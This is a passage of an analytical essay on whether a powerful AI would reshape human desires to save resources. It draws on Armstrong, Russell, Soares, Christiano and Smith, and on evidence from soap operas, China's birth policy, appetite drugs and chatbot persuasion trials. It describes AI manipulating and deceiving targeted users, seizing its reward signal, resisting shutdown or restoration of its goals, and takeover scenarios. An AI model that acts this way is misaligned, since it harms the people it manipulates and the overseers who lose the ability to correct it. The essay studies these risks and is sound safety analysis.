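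Armstrong then has the agent judge each outcome by the values it will hold in that outcome. This still fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts the answer will be cake. Asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking still gives 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice some of its utility to hear that cake is right.

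When compute is scarce, options that need less of it are easier to provide. Suppose an AI can provide either one child or three simulated gardens, and thinks people are equally likely to want either. It expects them to choose children if it asks. By Armstrong's calculation, the AI scores 1 if it asks, 1.5 if it provides three gardens without asking, and 3 if it first persuades people to want gardens. Armstrong also lists milder methods, such as asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, and asking when people are tired.

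To rule such tricks out, Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics. Let P(u) be the agent's probability that u is the right set of values. Then for every action a and every fact h,

expected value of P(u) after a, given h = P(u), given h

This condition means that the agent must never be able to predict which way an action will shift its view of what is right. An agent that expects to hear "children" must already believe that children are what people want. It can still ask a question that might move the probability from one half to 0 or to 1, as long as it thinks both results are equally likely. Persuading people to want gardens breaks the condition, because the agent knows in advance which way the probability will go. The words "given h" matter when the agent doesn't yet know which option is harder. Without them, it would avoid finding out that the right option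 is the harder one. An AI short of compute, for example, would avoid learning that people want whatever takes the most compute.

Whether a value-following AI could meet this condition depends on what "right" means. If it means whatever people want after the AI has acted, persuasion changes the right answer, and the AI can foresee the change. If it means what people want at some fixed date, no later action can change it and the condition can hold, but the AI is then following the frozen list of U'' again. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies the condition, and describes a simpler agent that is indifferent to changes in its values.

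### Russell's reply

Russell's own design for a safe AI is a value learner. Its only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Unless something prevents it, such an AI could meet its objective by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, gives Russell's answer as having the robot optimise "the reward itself" instead of a proxy. The reader could not see how that would work. The answer seems to come from another part of the book, where Russell discusses machines that tamper with their own reward signal. If a robot gets a point whenever its owner presses a button marked "good", and its only goal is to get points, it will seize the button. Russell's remedy is to have the robot treat each press as evidence of how well it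 is doing, so that seizing the button would only destroy that evidence. This gives the robot a good reason not to seize the button, but it doesn't stop the robot from changing the owner's desires, because an owner who has come to like things that take little computing to provide will press the button sincerely, and the presses will still be accurate evidence.

Later in the book, Russell gives a different answer about preference change. Machines cannot treat human preferences as untouchable, because any useful robot will affect them. "One possible solution", Russell writes, is for machines to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning here their preferences about the process by which their preferences change, rather than the direction. Wanting to want less cake is different. In Russell's view, someone who wants this already prefers a future with less cake and lacks only the ability to act on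 it. But a person might accept travelling, joining a lively intellectual community or going away to think without knowing how it will change their preferences. Russell calls a process preference-neutral if the person does not expect it to push their preferences in any particular direction. A blow to the head might also be neutral in this sense, so people must also find the process acceptable.

As a rough test, suppose everyone in the ten-person example also wishes that nobody tamper with their desires, and that this wish counts as much as v ordinary desires. If the score is satisfied minus frustrated desires, building ten children and leaving minds alone gets −10 + 10v, while persuading people to want one child gets 8 − 10v. Leaving minds alone wins once v is above 0.9, so even a mild wish protects the desire for children from direct persuasion. But adding a hundred easy desires per person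 scores 988 − 10v, so v has to be about 50 to prevent that, and the AI could then add a thousand. Meta-preferences can protect people reliably only if they limit what the AI may do, instead of being added to the sum. Even then, they face Zinke's objection that someone could alter the meta-preference first.

A superintelligence could also steer people's desires using processes that look neutral to them. Russell compares an acceptable process to an experiment whose result nobody knows in advance, but an AI that plans someone's travels may know the result. It could look through a thousand itineraries that all seem open-ended to the traveller and pick the one most likely to leave them wanting a smaller family. To prevent this, the AI as well as the traveller would have to expect the process to be neutral, which comes close to Armstrong's condition.

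Honest information raises the same difficulty. Russell distinguishes preference change from preference update, in which people learn more about what they already prefer, as when they taste an unfamiliar fruit. An AI could tell would-be parents only true things, but select the ones that discourage them from having children.

Another of Russell's safeguards is deference. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let the owner switch it off. If an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the owner, acting at once has an expected value of 0. Letting the owner decide raises the expected value to 0.5, because the owner stops the robot in the bad case. This calculation assumes the owner's preferences are fixed. If the robot could first persuade the owner to like the action, and judged the action by what the owner wanted afterwards, it would expect a value of 1. It could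 still sincerely defer to the owner, because the owner would no longer want to switch it off.

Russell wants machines to follow the current preferences of current people. If the people of 2099 decide, after proper deliberation, to override preferences built in by the people of 2019, Russell thinks they should be able to, because they and their descendants will live with the consequences. That rules out a frozen list of preferences, which would have removed the incentive to change the desires of the people on it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats how machines should handle changes in preferences as an open research problem. A machine might serve a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average over time, and Russell does not choose between these. Russell also warns that a machine could gradually make preferences easier to satisfy by subtly changing people's surroundings,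 much as culture and propaganda already shape what people want to suit those in power.

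## Would changing desires be the cheapest way to save resources?

An AI with a reason to reduce demand could limit what people get without changing what they want. Suppose a hundred couples each want three children, and the AI has enough spare compute for two hundred children. It could persuade every couple to want only two, or it could refuse them a third. Either way it supports two hundred children, so persuasion saves no extra compute. Persuasion's only advantage is that it avoids leaving a hundred desires frustrated.

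Changing desires is therefore better for the AI than rationing only if frustrated desires are bad for it. They might lower its score, or frustrated people might resist. Suppressing resistance would probably take few resources. In the discussion under Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter argues that running several superintelligent AI police for every human would take little energy compared with the roughly 100 watts that the human's body uses. Policing uploads would take even less, because they can't have a child without hardware and the AI decides who gets it.

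Rationing is also harder to escape than a change of desires, because a limit on hardware stops even a lineage that still wants to multiply. A change of desires has to reach everyone and last permanently, since a single such lineage can restart the growth.

| Measure | What it saves | What people want and don't get | AI most likely to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share per person | Growth in each person's use | Anything that costs more than the share | One that cares slightly |
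| Children funded from parents' share | All growth beyond the original shares | Many descendants who are all rich | Value-following |
| Cap on births | Growth in numbers | Further children | Value-following, if people agree to it |
| Slower digital minds | Power, but not computing per subjective year | Keeping pace with faster minds | Value-following, if people agree to it |
| Simulated goods | The matter and energy in real goods | The real thing | One that scores people's reports |
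| Changed desires | As much as rationing to the same level | Nothing, judged by the new desires | Preference maximiser that counts frustration |
| Removal | Everything | Everything | Indifferent |

### What rationing would leave people without

If every newborn gets a fixed share of resources, total demand still grows with the population, so an AI that wanted a firm limit would have to fix the total for humanity. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that life within such a limit could be very good, because protecting and governing people would take only a fraction of the resources set aside for them. But nobody could grow into a mind on the scale of the strongest AIs, since a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. In the very distant future, when resources run out everywhere, a small allotment would also mean shorter lives or fewer people.

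An AI could fix total energy use without limiting family size or changing anyone's desire for children if it required parents to support their children from their own share. If it divided a millionth of the Sun's output equally among today's 8.2 billion people, each would have about 19 million times the 2,400 watts that the average person uses now. A family could then double in size 24 times before each member's share fell to 2,400 watts. If families kept growing, their descendants would eventually run short, despite having had no say in how many of them there were.

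A cap on births limits the part of demand that compounds and leaves people's other desires alone. If people never die, the cap has to be below two children per couple. If couples who wanted more children could buy birth allowances from couples who wanted fewer, the same number of births would satisfy more people.

Running digital minds more slowly saves power without denying them anything inside their own world. Uploads running at a thousandth of normal speed would use about a thousandth of the power, and a calendar year would feel to them like nine hours. If their population grew by 1% per subjective year, it would grow by only 0.001% per calendar year. The volume that machines could reach at the speed of light would grow faster than that for the first 300,000 years. But each subjective year would take as much computing as before, so slowing down helps an AI that is short of power more than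 one that is using up a fixed stock of fuel.

Simulated goods can replace a yacht or a mountain range, but they help little when people want children. A simulated child with a mind takes as much computing as any other digital mind. A puppet child, with no mind and an AI supplying its words, might take far less and fool the parents all their lives. But the parents still wouldn't have the child they wanted, so an AI that scores satisfaction by how the world is would gain nothing from the puppet. If it went by what parents reported, it would score the puppet as highly as a child.

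A value-following AI would presumably let people choose among these measures, and people might well combine several. A preference maximiser that counts frustrated desires against its score would prefer to change desires, even if rationing saved just as many resources.

### Why an indifferent AI would not bother to edit people

An AI indifferent to people would save more resources by removing them than by any kind of rationing. Changing people's desires takes resources, and they still need food or hardware for as long as they exist. Removing them takes resources only once and frees everything they would have used. The AI would have reason to change people's desires only if it valued the changed people more than whatever else it could make from the same resources.

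Soares expects people to fail that test. An indifferent AI can take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's, provided that living things yield more energy than it takes to collect. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. Even if the AI left living things alone, they would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun to collect its light. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, and that taking people apart looks easier than watching them forever. The estimate about AI police counts against only this last reason.

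An AI might find people useful and still not keep them as they are. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values symmetry and rates human bodies highly for it. Such an AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer improved people, and store them using few resources instead of letting them walk around.

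They compare this to farming. Farmers keep hens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, and over the centuries they have bred hens that lay faster. Some modern meat chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Even farmers who are closer to their cattle don't let them mate freely, because breeding affects future profits. Poultry breeders have gone further and altered something like a desire for children. A hen that sits on her eggs to hatch them stops laying, so breeders have largely removed the urge to sit from commercial laying hens.

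These animals are at least useful to the farmer. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even useful people would not be safe for long, just as cows may not be once companies can make beef without them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues more hopefully that farm animals suffer as a side effect of extracting something valuable from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from people. It would have no practical motive to treat them badly, and if it cared about them at all, it could keep them well using a small share of its resources. Both arguments make it unlikely that a superintelligence in full control would keep people and edit them for profit.

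An indifferent AI has a better reason to change people's desires earlier, while they can still switch it off or own the data centres it runs in. But only their desires about the AI would matter then, since whether they wanted children would hardly affect its chances of staying in operation.

### Would a little kindness protect people's desires?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, replied to Soares's post with the objection that very little kindness would be enough to lead an AI to spare humanity. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Most human societies would willingly spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for the whole world, on many aims, including treating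 fictional characters well.

A trillionth of what a superintelligence could reach is also a great deal. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars.

Christiano thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In his view, the most likely causes are a war between rival AIs or a weak AI that kills in order to win. Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. The two disagree about what would happen to the humans.

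Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that an AI couldn't simply care about people a little. If it had millions of small preferences, and one was for "free people getting what they want", they say the others would distort that one, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

An AI could interpret the phrase in many ways without distorting it. It might grant any wish that fit within a small energy budget, even a wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly every animal as a person and create ideal conditions for nematodes.

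Christiano replied that people trying to help a weaker species would try something else if they found that it hated the help. Soares was less confident that asking would be enough, because people's preferences are not very consistent. They might agree to every step in a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange shifted Soares's view somewhat, and Christiano's argument seemed to him to support at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

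Human behaviour gives some support to both sides. People who love their dogs often neuter them and don't consider it cruel. But a dog can't explain what it wants, and Christiano was talking about creatures that can. Christiano seems right that preserving people would take few resources, but that doesn't mean an AI would preserve them as they are. The kindness of one species is also weak evidence about what other minds would do.

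If a superintelligent AI did change people's desires, saving resources would be a poor explanation. Christiano estimates that it would gain at most a billionth more resources if there were no people at all, so it would gain even less by making people want less. It would be changing them to suit its own preferences, and it might just as easily prefer people who wanted more children.

Resources would start to matter if the population kept growing. If an AI gave humanity a billionth of the Sun's output, that would cover about 19,000 times today's energy demand. Demand growing at 1% a year would reach that limit in roughly 1,000 years, and the AI would then have to enforce the limit or change what people wanted. Soares doubted that even an outcome this good would happen, and described it as small, limited and ultimately childless.

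### Why wouldn't the AI want less itself?

An AI that could rewrite human desires could presumably also rewrite its own objective to want less, which would leave more for everyone else. The economist Noah Smith makes a case for this in *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025), in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*. Economists usually assume that some small change in what people have would always make them better off. Smith argues that this assumption fails for an AI that can re-engineer itself to reach a "bliss point", where it needs nothing more and so has no use for endless energy or land.

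Smith thinks people are already moving in this direction. As societies have become richer, their consumption of goods has levelled off and spending has shifted towards services. Smith also proposes giving fairly smart AIs the power to modify their own objectives, so that a dangerous one could turn itself into a "harmless stoner".

The standard reply, which predates Smith's argument, is that an AI will protect the objective it already has. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books but, after a malicious suggestion, ends up with the goal of burning them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's reason to prevent such changes. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would calculate fewer if it made itself content with the digits it had, so its present goal gives it a reason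 not to make that change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved when each side is right. In their model, an agent can replace its utility function at any step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a factor γ each time, so the most an agent can score is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the maximum score is 10. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each game of chess it wins, plays one game per step, and wins half of them on average. If it keeps this goal, its expected score is 5. It could instead install a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever happens. It would then have no reason to play well, and might win only one game in ten.

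An agent that scores each future step by the goal it will have at that step expects 10 from changing its goal, so it makes the change. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic. An agent that scores the future by its present goal, and foresees how the change would affect its play, expects only 1, so it keeps its goal. They also describe an agent that uses its present goal but ignores how the change would affect its later behaviour. That agent is indifferent to the change and might damage itself by accident.

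So Smith's argument applies to an AI that judges a change by its future goals, while Omohundro's and Bostrom's apply to one that judges by its present goals and can predict the change's effects. The theorems assume that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do, which no real system does. Omohundro notes that the wording of a goal also matters. A chess robot whose goal is a large number in its register of wins can increase the number without winning games, much as Russell's robot could seize its owner's button.

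An AI that protects its own objective can still have a reason to change human desires, just as a cook told to serve the guests' favourite dish can have a reason to change their tastes. If the AI's objective was to serve people, making itself want less would mean serving them less.

Even an AI that reached a bliss point might still be harmful. A hedonistic agent would lose its bliss if its designers restored its old goal, so it would have a reason to stop them. An AI whose new goal rated every outcome equally, including its own shutdown, would have no reason to defend itself or do anything else. Everitt and colleagues warn of "survival agents" that care only about continuing to exist so they can enjoy their false rewards, but also accept that some contented agents might not mind being shut down.

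*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses the related case of an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal without changing its goal. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a powerful enough agent would want to use all available energy to build a fortress around the camera it receives its reward through, leaving none for people. This assumes that the agent can gain that much power and would beat humans in a contest.

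Bostrom makes a similar point about modest goals. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32 good ones, and collecting resources to check again, as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside for it. Smith's contented AI would leave resources to others only if its new goal penalized using them. A developer might not want such an AI anyway, since it would do its job poorly if it were content to do nothing.

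Smith has since become more worried about AI, mainly because a person might tell an obedient AI agent to make a deadly virus. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Liron Shapira, Smith put the risk of civilisational collapse or extinction at about 10%, ten times the previous estimate, but still thought that a godlike superintelligence would have little reason to kill people.

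One exception to goal preservation involves saving compute. Omohundro and Bostrom both say that an AI might delete part of its objective if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the AI knows which is the case, it can delete the half that doesn't apply to save memory. This wouldn't make the AI want less in practice, because the deleted half would never have affected what it did.

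Other agents can also give an AI a reason to change its own goals. Bostrom suggests that it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, provided they can check that its goals have changed. An AI that still depended on people might therefore make itself want less to win their trust. It would lose that reason to change once it no longer needed their trust, though by then it might want to keep its promises.

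## How far can human desires be changed, and do AI systems already change them?

People have long changed one another's desires, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The effects on births are hard to interpret because a couple with one child may want only one, may be unable to afford two, or may live where the law forbids a second.

### Brazilian soap operas

Fertility in Brazil fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never had a policy of limiting births, and for a time it banned advertisements for contraception. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) investigated whether television was partly responsible.

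Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, of a single network, Rede Globo. In 115 novelas shown between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had one. This was partly because a typical plot follows four or five families, and large families would make the cast unmanageable. The novelas did not explicitly discuss family planning.

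Globo's signal reached four of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. After accounting for the general decline in family size over time, women in areas with the signal had 0.29 fewer children on average than women in areas without it. Most of the gap existed because Globo first reached richer areas, where families were already smaller. When La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area before and after the signal arrived, the gap shrank to 0.024 children.

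That figure averages the number of children women aged 15 to 49 have ever had, so it responds slowly to changes in birth rates. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore also used the ages of children in the 1991 census to work out which women had given birth in each year. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) gives the results of the published version. The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. Television accounted for about 7% of the overall decline in fertility.

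The government gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and an area's earlier birth rates did not predict when Globo's signal would arrive. This makes it less likely that Globo simply expanded into places where births were already falling. Parents also seem to have paid attention to the novelas. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular names for newborns had a 33% chance of including a main character's name from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births.

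The census had no questions about attitudes, so it cannot show whether the novelas made women want fewer children or encouraged those who already wanted small families to have them. In a separate focus group, Brazilian women used pictures to depict television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as poorer, with more children and often unhappy. This makes it plausible that the novelas changed women's desires, but nobody measured such a change.

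A 5% reduction in fertility would make little difference to most families, but it would lower the average from 2.1 children per couple to 1.995, just low enough to keep the population finite if nobody dies. However, the reduction would have to be permanent and reach everyone, and the Brazilian data cover about two decades and show only averages.

### China's one-child policy

China limited births explicitly to save resources. *The Chinese biopolitical* (Greenhalgh, 2009) describes how, in 1979 and 1980, the government presented population growth as an economic and environmental crisis. It wanted to raise output per person partly by slowing population growth. An AI that maximised the share of desires satisfied could similarly raise that share by reducing the number of desires.

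Much of the scientific case for China's one-child policy came from Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. According to *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), an earlier article by Greenhalgh, Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, a group known for warning about the limits to growth, and persuaded China's leaders that one child per couple was the only solution.

McNicoll, in *Optimum Population*, sets out the calculation. Song and other systems engineers estimated that China could sustain 700 million people in the long run. They then treated fertility as an engineer treats the thrust of a rocket, as something to adjust over time so as to reach a target at the lowest cost. If N(t) is the population in year t, the cost to minimise was

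the sum of N(t) − 700 million over all years in which N(t) exceeds 700 million

Ten years at 1.2 billion people, for example, would add 5 billion person-years to this cost. The solution also had to meet several conditions:

- The population could never exceed 1.2 billion.
- Fertility could never fall below one child per woman.
- The number of old people relative to those of working age had to stay below a set limit.
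- The population had to move smoothly to 700 million and stay there.

The calculation's best solution was to cut fertility quickly to one child, hold it there for 50 years, and then let it return to replacement. McNicoll notes that the calculation left out the hardship this path would cause. Its objective and constraints also left out how many children people wanted.

The policy that followed restricted what people could do. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) reports that in 1983 China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, and fitted 17.8 million contraceptive coils. The government would not have needed a campaign like that if its citizens had already wanted only one child.

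China's one-child policy explains less of the fall in births than many people assume. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, under an earlier campaign that was also coercive. At least 70% of the total decline came before the policy began. Fertility then fluctuated for most of the 1980s. *Challenging Myths* attributes most of the later decline to economic development. In 16 other countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits, annual births fell from an average of 35.6 per thousand people to 22 by 1998.

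### What happened when China lifted the limits

If the law had been the main thing holding down births in China, they should have risen sharply after 2016, when the country began allowing every couple two children. SCCEI's *China’s Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want* summarises a study by Hanming Fang, Chang Liu and Shenghui Yang, who compared two groups of women who had one child as of late 2015. One group had just gained permission to have a second child, while the other already had permission.

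The new permission led to only 0.025 extra births per eligible woman over two years, and all of the increase came from women who wanted at least two children. The study used a 2017 survey of nearly 250,000 women. Among those of childbearing age, 32% wanted one child and 55% wanted two, and the average number wanted was between 1.6 and 1.85 in every age group. If every woman had exactly as many children as she wanted, births would rise by at most 24% above their 2015 level.

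Desired family size was low after the limits ended, but this doesn't show that the limits caused it. Each additional sibling a woman had was associated with wanting 0.04 more children. At that rate, an only child would want 0.08 fewer children than someone with two siblings, which explains little of the gap. Money seems to matter more. Of the women who were not planning more children, 58.8% gave the cost of raising them as the main reason. Some may have adjusted their wishes to what they could afford, which philosophers call forming adaptive preferences. The ideal family size people reported in Chinese cities rose somewhat when the two-child policy began, so the old rule had probably lowered some answers.

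Other countries reached low fertility without a one-child policy. Semafor's *China’s birthrate falls to lowest level on record* (2026) reports that Israel is the only wealthy nation with fertility above replacement.

China's leaders now want more births. According to Telegraph India's *China birthrate hits record low again despite aggressive push to boost fertility* (2026), President Xi Jinping has told officials to influence young people's views on marriage and family, and on 1 January 2026 the government put a 13% tax on condoms and contraceptive drugs. Annual births nevertheless fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). Part of that fall is due to a shrinking number of women of childbearing age. Still, the state has had little success in making people want more children,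 even though it was earlier able to stop millions from having children they wanted.

### How many children do people want now?

Surveys of ideal family size give some idea of what people would ask for if an AI could pay for everything. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Xinhua's *Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable* (2026) reports that two children was the most common ideal in most regions, with larger families more popular in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Money and housing were the most important barriers, rated as important by 72% of respondents.

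In Japan, married couples' ideal number of children averaged 2.18 in 2025, but they planned to have only 1.95, according to Xinhua's *Ratio of Japanese singles seeking marriage drops below 80 pct* (2026). If people never died, a population whose couples averaged 1.95 children would eventually level off, while one averaging 2.18 would grow without limit. An AI that removed every obstacle to having children could therefore create a demand problem without changing anyone's desires.

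Japan's population as a whole probably wants fewer children than its married couples do. Among unmarried people aged 18 to 34, 33.0% of men and 32.4% of women said they wanted no children. Those shares had risen by 9.8 and 8.8 percentage points since 2021, although the government would have preferred them to fall. So what people say they want can change a good deal in four years.

### Drugs that reduce appetite

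Drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy are the clearest case of a chemical that weakens a basic drive. They imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals, and people who take them feel less hungry.

Sylvia Hristakeva and Jura Liaukonyte of Cornell University and Leo Feler of the market research firm Numerator studied how drugs such as Ozempic affect food shopping. They had purchase records from about 150,000 American households and surveys asking whether anyone in the household took the drugs. According to New Atlas, they compared how each household's spending changed after someone started taking them with how spending changed in similar households without a user. The figures below are from accounts of the study in Dubach (2026), in *Ozempic is Reshaping the Fast Food Industry*, CED Clinic's *The No-Hunger Games* and Just Drinks.

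| Spending | Change |
|---|---|
| All groceries, first six months | −5.3% |
| All groceries, months 7 to 12 | −4.0% |
| All groceries, after stopping the drug | −1.9% (could be zero) |
| Savoury snacks | −10.1% |
| Sweet baked goods | −8.8% |
| Fast food | −8.0% |
| Alcohol | −1.4% (could be zero) |

The users themselves probably cut back by more than this, because the figures cover the whole household's food. In HealthDay's *Hidden grocery benefit found for GLP-1 drugs* (2026), Hristakeva said that only a few kinds of food, such as fresh fruit and yogurt, showed increases, and that these were modest.

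The effect seems to last only while people keep taking the drug. According to Dubach, about 34% of users stop, and their households then spend 11.4% more on sweets and chocolate than they did before the users started the drug. An AI that relied on a drug like this to save resources would have to keep giving it to people for life.

Many people take these drugs because they want to want less food, like the person in Russell's example who wants to want less cake. The drugs' success is therefore weak evidence about people who would resist the change. Nobody has found a drug that similarly reduces the desire for children. Contraceptives prevent births, but someone can take them for years and still want a child.

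### Persuasion by language models

Language models can try to persuade people without access to their bodies, and millions of people already talk to these models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments on how persuasive they are. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

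The most advanced models as of May 2025 shifted opinions by about 10 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word text it wrote moved them by 6.1. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points.

Some of the results make very powerful persuasion look less likely. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points on average. Training a model with ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model would need about 10²⁵ times as much training compute to shift opinions by 50 points. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but it suggests that scale alone won't make a model irresistible.

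Training methods may matter more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, apparently because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence also made them more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also made models' claims less accurate, so people were not simply responding to better information.

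Models can influence actions as well as opinions. In an experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. However, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a method that changes people's attitudes may not change their behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI did better than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, both at changing attitudes and at getting people to donate real money.

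*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to desires by measuring what people consider important. Its 200 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, and those who talked with one of three language models gave higher priority to personal concerns. The trial was small and the effect was temporary, so it can't show that conversation changes lasting goals.

A chatbot's effect on what people intend to do can fade within weeks. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could make parents more willing to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer (*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, 2026). The 1,297 parents took part online, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). The chatbot made parents more willing at first, but after 45 days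 only those who had seen ordinary public health materials were still more willing than parents who had seen nothing. Neither approach increased the number who reported vaccinating their children.

There seems to be no published trial of whether a chatbot can change how many children people want or how much they want to consume. Shifting an opinion by ten points is very different from changing a drive. Someone in an experiment may have thought little about the political issue beforehand and can easily move a slider, while someone who wants a child may have wanted one for years and has family and friends who also influence that wish. But we can infer little from a nine-minute conversation about what an AI could do as somebody's daily companion for twenty years.

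### When training rewards influence

In the persuasion trials, researchers chose the position and told the model to argue for it. A system can also learn to influence people without being told to, if influencing them improves its score.

Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, raised this worry before chatbots did. Suppose a site offers a user one video a day for 30 days. The user clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 30% of political ones, but would click on 80% of political videos after being offered them for ten days. Offering only gardening videos would get 15 clicks. Offering only political videos would get 3 clicks in the first ten days and 16 in the next twenty, or 19 in total. A program that maximises today's clicks will offer gardening, while one that maximises clicks over the month will offer politics and change the user's tastes.

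This is the incentive behind Russell's claim that social media programs push people towards extreme views. It explains why a program might do so, but doesn't show how much any real program has changed what people want. A user may watch more political videos each month because of the site or because an election is approaching.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common when it earns a reward. The reward was approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

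A simple calculation shows why approval can reward this. Say an honest answer wins approval from 70% of all users, while a manipulative one wins it from 95% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval is

- 70% for a model that is honest with everyone
- 21.5% for a model that manipulates everyone
- 70.5% for a model that manipulates only vulnerable users

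The gain from targeting is only half a percentage point, but training can reinforce small gains over many conversations. Targeting is also hard to notice, because an inspector who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Real users met a milder version of the problem in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model flatter people too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. People who enjoy flattery haven't necessarily acquired new desires, however. Williams and Carroll's experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to seek influence, but their users were simulated, so the experiments are not good evidence of how far real people's desires would move.

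The same kind of training could favour desires that take less computing to satisfy. Suppose a developer rewards a model for user approval minus the cost of the computing it uses. If users love films made just for them, but could learn to like still pictures nearly as much, the model would score higher by encouraging them to prefer pictures. It could do this without any concept of saving resources. Williams and Carroll did not test this case, but the prediction follows from the same incentive.

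### What means would a superintelligence have?

The least speculative method would be to change people's circumstances and culture. A superintelligence that controlled housing, wages and entertainment could make small families cheaper and more attractive without any new science. People might not notice the effect on births for years. In Brazil, economists needed maps of television coverage and census records to detect television's effect on births. But this method would work slowly, and many people would still want large families.

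It is harder to judge how much a superintelligence could change people's desires by talking to them. By definition it would be a better persuader than any human, but some desires may be impossible to change by argument, just as even a perfect chess player can't win from a hopeless position. The trials so far are consistent with Hal Finney's belief, in the exchange with Dai, that persuasion has strong limits. But they used much weaker systems and short conversations, so they don't show where the limits are.

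Dai answered that an AI could modify people physically instead. Appetite drugs make this more believable, because they weaken a drive that natural selection strongly favored. The hens that no longer want to sit on their eggs show that breeding can weaken a parental urge, at least in birds and over many generations. A drug or genetic change that removes the human desire for children but leaves the person otherwise much the same is still conjecture.

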